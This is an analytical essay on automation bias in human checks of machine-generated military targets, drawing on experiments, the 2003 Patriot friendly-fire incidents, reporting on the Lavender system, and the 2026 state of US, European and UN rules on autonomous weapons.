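Early research on automation bias used flight simulators. Aviation Today (2000) describes trials in which pilots used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system reported an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

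Shutting down the engine was reasonable, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engines and losing a healthy one usually does much less harm than ignoring a real fire. In a targeting chain, the same habit of acting on warnings could kill someone.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" signs they had expected but that had never appeared. An officer who reports after a strike that he saw a rifle may be honestly mistaken, so investigators need a recording of what was on his screen.

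A related study, *Automation*, compared people doing the same task with and without a computer aid. Those with the aid tended to miss events it failed to report but did modestly better on all other events. A patrol robot's alerts could likewise draw its operator's attention to the people the software detects and away from those it misses.

### From the public to West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shapes of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

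People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more likely to follow its advice.

The 23% is not an error rate, though. In practice the average participant identified 2.65 planes out of five correctly, barely better than guessing. Some participants were told that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing", and someone who is guessing should probably listen to such an algorithm. They had no way of knowing that it was no more accurate than one still in testing.

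In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, the survey group switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 18.2% of the time (margin of error 15.0% to 21.3%) and the cadets 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%). The two ranges do not overlap.

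These rates understate how often the AI's mistakes became final answers, because they don't count people who had already made the same mistake and so didn't switch. Practice scores give a rough estimate of the size of that group. If 23% of cadets started with the wrong answer and another 8% switched to it, about 31% of the AI's wrong labels ended up as the cadets' final answers.

| | Young public | Cadets |
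|---|---|---|
| Right in practice, without advice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 18% | 8% |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice (estimate) | 35% | 11% |
| AI mistakes that became the final answer (estimate) | 66% | 31% |

By this estimate, the cadets stopped about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes and the public stopped one-third. Tossing a coin would have stopped half.

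Something other than military training may explain the gap. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and they took part three years later, when more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. The cadets were also students, and none of them was choosing a real target.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is poor evidence that soldiers ignore good advice, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who kept a first answer that was already right.

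All these participants also gave their own answer before receiving any advice. An officer reviewing a nomination usually sees the machine's label first and may never form a separate opinion.

### A simulated drone and a real time limit

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people control of a simulated armed drone. According to UC Merced, where the researchers work, participants saw eight photographs for less than a second each, with symbols marking them as allies or enemies. They then decided whether to fire at one of the targets, and a robot gave its opinion. The first of the two experiments used 135 undergraduates.

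The students' first choices were right about 70% of the time. After the robot's unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50% of the time, UC Merced reports. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and had urged them to treat the task as real, but the students knew that nobody would die. They also got only one glimpse of each image, while an officer can often look again.

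Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. In the aircraft study, the harder rounds changed both how long people had and how much of the plane they could see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure directly in pathology, where people use AI to assess tissue samples. Under time pressure, participants were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement for the AI's mistake, but they relied on the AI more and their mistakes were larger. If this applies to targeting, a rushed officer might accept as many wrong nominations as an unhurried one but make larger errors, for example about how many people are near the target.

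There is less research on people who do this work professionally. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave 22 drone operators a hypothetical target identification system with either high or low reliability. The study was meant to establish a way of varying trust for later experiments, so it was only a first step towards measuring how well operators catch mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns

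In the first weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if a person approves, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

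British investigators found many causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's identification transmitter had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification signal, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course.

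More time helps only if the person can use it to get better information. The crew had much longer than the 10 seconds in the aircraft experiments, but they had little to look at except a symbol meaning "missile".

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a "second look" before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and had not decided to shoot at anything. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once, and its missile hit the F/A-18.

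The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 flights, but those were two of the 11 engagements by American units. As with false alarms at a fence, when real targets are rare, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of engagements are mistakes.

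John Hawley, an Army psychologist, warned about Patriot's automation in 1992. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he identified automation bias as one cause but cautioned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army taught them. He later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

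In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine +972 on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Fortune (2024). They also said the military knew Lavender was only about 90% accurate.

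In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the person was male. The same officer called the human role a "rubber stamp". Common Dreams quotes an officer known as B., who also described checks of "just a few seconds".

The Israeli military denied using AI to create kill lists, SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024) reported. It called Lavender "simply a database", according to GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*. The Conversation reported that the military also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Neither that rule nor the anonymous accounts of six people can establish how carefully officers across the military verified targets.

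The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but it received them through Abraham, according to The Washington Times (2024), so its story is not a separate confirmation. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an officer who approved a doubtful target may have been following the rules rather than trusting a machine too much.

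No one has verified how many officers worked this way, what checks others had done before the 20 seconds began, or how many of the people they approved were not militants. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man.

The length of the list does not fully explain why the checks were so short. Twenty officers working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 names in less than three weeks, spending five minutes on each. Officers told +972 that most people on the list were of low importance. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue all contributed.

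### From Kuwait and Gaza to a patrol robot

Neither case involved a patrol robot, but an officer at headquarters who receives only a robot's label and coordinates may be in much the same position as the Patriot crew. The operator of an armed robot is better placed to judge the target because they can keep watching the person.

Lavender is a weaker comparison because it reportedly scored people from data about them, whereas a robot starts with something its camera can see. The officers' accounts are more relevant to how people check targets once the task becomes routine. A border guard who has dismissed a hundred alarms set off by goats may check the next one as briefly as those officers said they checked names, although the guard's habit would be to reject targets and theirs was to approve them.

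### The case for machine advice

People also make many mistakes without a machine. The West Point cadets practised with clear pictures, no time limit and feedback after every answer, and still got 23% of the planes wrong. Soldiers under fire would probably do worse. If a program were right 95% of the time, cadets who always accepted its answer would get only 5% wrong.

Ignoring a machine can also be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

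This argument for machine advice is strong only if the program is as accurate at a real border as it was in testing. A program's mistakes can also spread further than one person's. Ten robots running the same software might all mistake the same pipe for a rifle, which ten tired guards would not do.

Supporters also argue that software frees attention by taking over clerical work. The pathology experiment gives this argument some support, since time pressure hurt people's performance less when they had AI assistance. But new equipment can also take up attention. In one experiment on combat teams, soldiers who received pictures from an uncrewed vehicle responded to threats more slowly and reported a heavier workload, partly because the equipment was new to them. Neither experiment tested whether officers would use the time they saved to examine targets more carefully.

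The Tornado inquiry supports the claim that more sensors can protect bystanders. Investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the plane as friendly if they had been connected to the wider air-defence picture. That connection might have saved two lives. For civilians on the ground, the benefit depends on what information reaches the person deciding whether to fire.

On this evidence, good software can reduce the total number of mistakes, but the person who approves the targets it proposes may still miss many of the remaining mistakes. An army that adopts the software for its accuracy should not assume that human reviewers will catch them.

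### What might make the check better

Showing officers the original images is sensible, but they may not use them. The pilots had five other indicators and shut down the engine anyway. An army could instead hide the software's label until the officer has recorded what he sees. The aircraft experiments used that order, but they had no comparison group that saw the label first, so they do not measure how much the order helps.

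Some direct evidence supports stating uncertainty. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The young members of the public responded almost the same way in both cases. Trained people may therefore use such information, though in this experiment it misled them, because the well-tested adviser was no more accurate.

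Longer explanations may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. The review found more promise in designs that make people verify the advice themselves.

An army could also slip false nominations into the queue, with a safeguard that prevents a launch if an officer approves one. None of these experiments tested this in a targeting chain. The clearest benefit is that the army would learn how often its officers catch mistakes, but it would need many of them. If an officer catches all of 20 false nominations, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The officer would have to catch 59 in a row for the army to be equally confident that the rate is below 5%.

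Fake nominations might also keep officers alert. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. But an officer who knows that some nominations are fake may start rejecting real ones.

A second reviewer may catch fewer errors than simple arithmetic suggests. If each of two officers wrongly approves 10% of false nominations, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 1%. But when researchers compared two-person crews with people working alone, both automation bias and the false memories about the engine fire persisted in the crews. People also follow other people's advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants switched their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as well tested. The second officer should therefore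 decide before learning what the first one chose.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots answerable for their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, and other officers would not have learned from it what that order did in automatic mode.

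Training is more promising, though hard to sustain. In the research on crews, students who were taught about automation bias missed fewer events. After 2003, the US Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the software's classifications. Ten years later, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still judged their training inadequate for complex engagements.

Limiting the number of nominations would shorten the queue and give each officer more time, but none of these experiments tested such a limit. The Tornado case suggests that a limit would help most when waiting brings new information, such as a change of course or a second camera's view. If the officer would only look at the same label for longer, the army would do better to use the extra minute to send the robot to look from another side.

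## What law and policy require

A soldier's right to shoot someone at a fence depends on whether there is an armed conflict and, if there is, on that person's part in it. Outside armed conflict, human rights law protects everyone's right to life, and guards may use guns only under the strict rules that apply to police. In armed conflict, soldiers may also attack enemy fighters under the laws of war. A soldier who fires a robot's gun from a control room has the same duties as a sentry at the fence, and so does an officer who orders a drone strike based on a robot's report.

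Soldiers who do police work at a border have to follow the rules for police, because a government can't switch to the wartime rules just by sending in its army. During a war, the police rules still protect people who have nothing to do with the fighting, such as smugglers. Private guards at a depot usually have no more right to shoot than any other citizen acting in self-defence.

### A man cutting a fence

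In a hypothetical case, a patrol robot's thermal camera shows a man cutting a border fence at two in the morning. The operator can speak to him through a loudspeaker, fire the robot's machine gun, or ask a headquarters for a loitering munition, which would take six minutes to arrive. Guards could get there in ten minutes.

If the country is at peace, the operator should follow the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress adopted in 1990. Courts use them to interpret the right to life, although they are not a treaty. Police may fire at someone only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few similarly grave cases, and only if milder methods would fail. They may shoot to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Before firing, they must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough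 time for the person to obey, unless the warning would endanger someone or clearly be pointless.

The man is damaging a fence and may be about to cross a border illegally, but he isn't threatening anyone's life. The operator can order him to stop and can send the guards, but can't shoot him if he ignores the order and climbs through. The operator also can't shoot him for smashing the robot, since nobody is aboard. If the guards arrive and he points a rifle at them, the operator may fire, after a warning if there is time for one.

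The drone's munition is even harder to justify than the robot's gun. If there is time to wait six minutes for a drone, the threat is probably not imminent, and someone may have time to try a less harmful response. The explosion may also hurt people nearby. An attacker who keeps killing people for half an hour would be a rare exception.

If the country is at war, the officer who approves an attack must follow three rules listed in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026): distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

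The rule of distinction requires the officer to decide whether the man is a lawful target. If he is an enemy soldier opening a path for an assault, the officer may order an attack without warning him, even though the man is threatening nobody at that moment. Some lawyers argue that soldiers should capture him instead if they safely can. If he is a smuggler, he is a civilian and the officer may not attack him. If he is a villager cutting the fence so that fighters can come through, he has probably lost his protection from attack while he is doing it.

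All three men would look much the same on a thermal camera. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an officer who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, though they accept many of its rules as binding custom.

Under the rule of proportionality, the officer must not order an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. That harm includes injury to a family asleep in a hut beside the fence, but not the death of the enemy soldier being targeted. Killing one man carrying bolt cutters may bring little advantage unless a hundred fighters are waiting behind him.

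The officer must do everything feasible to check the target, choose a weapon that puts fewer civilians at risk, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. If the robot could drive close enough in two minutes to show whether the man is in uniform, and waiting would do no harm, the officer should wait. If the man surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, he is no longer a lawful target.

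### Why there is no minimum number of seconds

Neither body of law sets a minimum time for deciding. The police rule about warnings comes closest, but it gives the person at the fence time to obey rather than the officer time to think. A guard facing a raised rifle may have one second to decide, and a five-second minimum could get the guard killed. Five seconds would also be far too short for deciding whether to attack a parked truck that will still be there in an hour. Under the laws of war, the time required depends on what is "feasible", which governments generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances.

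A force partly creates those circumstances. If one officer receives 30 nominations an hour, they have at most two minutes on average for each. The officer may do everything possible in that time, but the force could have assigned a second officer. The duty to take precautions also applies to the people who plan an attack, so a lawyer could argue that the planners broke the law even if the officer did not.

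The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar argument in McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom in 1995. British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, believing that they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no weapons or detonator on them and there was no bomb in their car, though police later found explosives in a second car, in Spain. By ten votes to nine, the court held that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the soldiers' superiors had presented guesses as certainties. It did not fault the soldiers, who had honestly believed what they were told.

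Targeting software can mislead an officer in the same way when it shows a score of 0.50 only as "armoured vehicle". The judgment is a good precedent for investigating what information a network gives the person who approves force, as well as what that person did. However, the vote was close, the case concerned a police-style operation, and the judgment doesn't bind the United States.

### The American directive

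The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also sets no minimum time. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the current text dates from 2023. Its central phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate".

Other U.S. Department of Defense requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Its controls must also make clear what the operator does and what the system does. That division was unclear to an officer in 2003, who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that one would then fire by itself.

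Most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces use them. The officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that realistic testing is planned, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive this senior review, but not the general requirement for human judgement or the laws of war.

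Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

| System at a base or on patrol | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Remote gun with no automatic mode; operator selects each target | No |
| The same gun with a mode in which it selects and shoots people by itself | Yes |
| Supervised automatic gun that stops a sudden or mass drone attack on a staffed base | No |
| Supervised automatic gun that defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle against drones | No |
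| Automatic device that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |
| Unarmed robot that reports a target's position | Directive does not apply |

The exemptions for defending bases and uncrewed vehicles cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and a person must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. They suit defence against small drones well, partly because shooting the wrong drone usually destroys only a machine. There is also little time to react, since a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres to a base in about 11 seconds, and several may arrive at once.

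A person running at the fence needs a minute to cover the same distance, so somebody usually has time to look and call out a warning. The decision is also harder, because it may depend on who the person is and whether they are surrendering. A gun that selects people therefore falls outside the exemptions, even if it is guarding a base or another robot. The directive does not ban such a gun, though, and the senior officials could approve it.

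The exemption is less clear for vehicles with people inside. A truck speeding towards a gate is equipment, but destroying it kills the driver. The 2012 version of the directive avoided some of this difficulty by excluding humans as targets, whereas the 2023 version refers to materiel. A base commander who relied on the exemption to let a gun fire at trucks automatically would be stretching it, since it is best suited to unoccupied vehicles.

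The Pentagon has also been speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lawyers in September 2026 to complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo did not change the rules on when forces may use such weapons.

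### A rewrite of the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI while keeping systems reliable and controllable. There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the latest confirmed version.

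A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. If this became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own, though it would still have wide freedom to decide what was appropriate.

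According to NDTV, the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine warns that relying only on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not include them.

### British and European rules

Britain also makes the human role depend on context. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a 2024 British policy that requires "appropriate human oversight" and another defence document that commits to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The second document uses the campaigners' phrase but lets the Ministry of Defence decide how much involvement the context requires.

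Britain has a firmer duty because it has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires it to check whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon, or any new "means or method of warfare". A loitering munition plainly needs such a review. The requirement is less clear for software that only ranks targets, but the phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad enough to support a good argument that such software needs one too.

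In the European Union, the rules for a patrol robot depend on who uses it and why. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists AI that detects, recognises or identifies people in border control as a high-risk use. Once the duties for high-risk uses take effect, a robot that finds people for border police will need testing, record-keeping and a design that lets a person override it. The act is also meant to keep the people overseeing a system aware of automation bias, but the pilots' response to the false fire warning suggests that awareness may not be enough.

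The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would cover a robot like Hungary's Husky if border police used it to find people crossing the border, but not if an army used it to guard a barracks. If the police passed a sighting to an army drone crew, the act could cover the detection but not the strike. The exemption also gives governments a reason to describe border surveillance as national security.

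### The 2026 text

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Protocols to the treaty restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

In 2023, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to agree on the contents of a possible set of rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules would be binding (mandate reprinted in UN, 2025). In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). During one week in March 2026, the number rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because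 a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the membership.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented it the following week, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The report sets out what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, confirms that the laws of war apply, and requires human judgement and control. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk, including a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's likely effects.

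States agreed on the text but still disagreed about what it required. Türkiye said the passages on control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another automatic UN transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

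### The November review conference

CCW members began meeting on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, LB.ua reports, even though its army depends heavily on drones and ground robots.

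Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled, and the final talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", as quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Human Rights Watch called it "pushing the can down the road".

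The new mandate is real progress because the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument rather than list what one might contain. But no one has promised that the instrument will be binding, and any member can still block it in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty have far more votes in the UN General Assembly than in the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. The CCW has 128 members, so at least 35 of those states are outside it. They could join like-minded CCW members to write a separate treaty, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of those treaties. Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

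### The case for new rules and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. That would include tanks but exclude pickup trucks and farmhouses, which become lawful targets only because of how fighters use them.

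The Red Cross's best argument is that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where. A commander who activates a gun at midnight cannot judge whether a man it detects at the fence at 2 a.m. will be a soldier, or whether he will be trying to surrender. Limiting the weapon's targets to tanks makes the prediction easier, but a tank's crew may also be trying to surrender.

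Austria's main argument for a treaty is that common rules would make the law clearer. Without them, each country interprets the law for itself, and the differences could undermine it. American and British policies support this point, since both depend on words like "appropriate" that each government defines. A government can also rewrite its own policy much more easily than a treaty. President Trump, for example, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the American policy.

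Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons because, in its view, existing law already applies to them in full. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose its form. It also argues that these weapons can reduce the harm that war does.

The case for relying on existing law is good, whatever one thinks of Russia's own conduct. The law already prohibits using a weapon among civilians if nobody can direct it at a military target, whether a person or software aims it. A broad ban might rule out an automatic weapon that would kill fewer bystanders than an artillery shell, and a government that ignores the existing rules might also ignore a new treaty.

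The main weakness of this argument is that existing law leaves much to judgement in each attack, and outsiders rarely learn how those judgements were made. A clear ban on automatic guns that target people would give officers and courts a simpler rule. Compliance would still be hard to check, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a gun's automatic mode is off.

### When a person approves every strike

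If a robot found a man at a fence, software labeled him an enemy soldier, and an officer approved an attack with a click three seconds later, most proposed rules on autonomous weapons probably would not apply.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The expert group later changed the draft, so the final wording may differ. The word "combination" is still useful because it could cover the robot, the network and the munition together, even if none of them could carry out the whole attack alone.

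However, the officer's click probably counts as an intervention, which would mean the chain is not an autonomous weapon. In that case, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect the man at the fence. The text's requirement for human control would not apply either, even though the officer had only three seconds to exercise control.

The draft covers weapons based on what they can do, so it might include some of these chains even with a human in the loop. Britain describes Asgard as having a human in the loop, but it might count as an autonomous weapon if, as the i Paper reported, it is technically able to run without one. On that reading, any network with a removable approval step could be an autonomous weapon, and many governments would probably reject a rule that broad.

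The American directive has a similar gap. It does not apply to an unarmed robot, and a munition is exempt from senior review if an operator selects its targets and it has no autonomous mode. The Pentagon defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. If software identified the man and the officer only clicked, a lawyer could argue that the officer did not select the target. But the directive doesn't specify how carefully an operator must look. It does require controls that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", even for semi-autonomous weapons, so a screen that hid the robot's pictures from the officer could fail that requirement.

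Ordinary law still applies to an officer who approves a strike. Approval does not make an attack on a smuggler any more lawful, and the officer still has a duty to check the target. But a treaty that covers only attacks without human approval gives an army a reason to keep an officer in the chain as a formality. Even that officer may sometimes refuse a bad strike, though the experiments on how people respond to machine advice give little reason to count on it.

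Negotiators could close much of the gap by counting approval as an intervention only when the person has enough information, time and authority to refuse. This rule would be hard to enforce, because any government could claim that its officers had all three, and an outsider would need the network's logs to check. A more modest rule would require governments to review targeting software before using it, whether or not a person approves each strike. Many already review new weapons this way, but they would have to agree that software that only proposes targets needs the same review.
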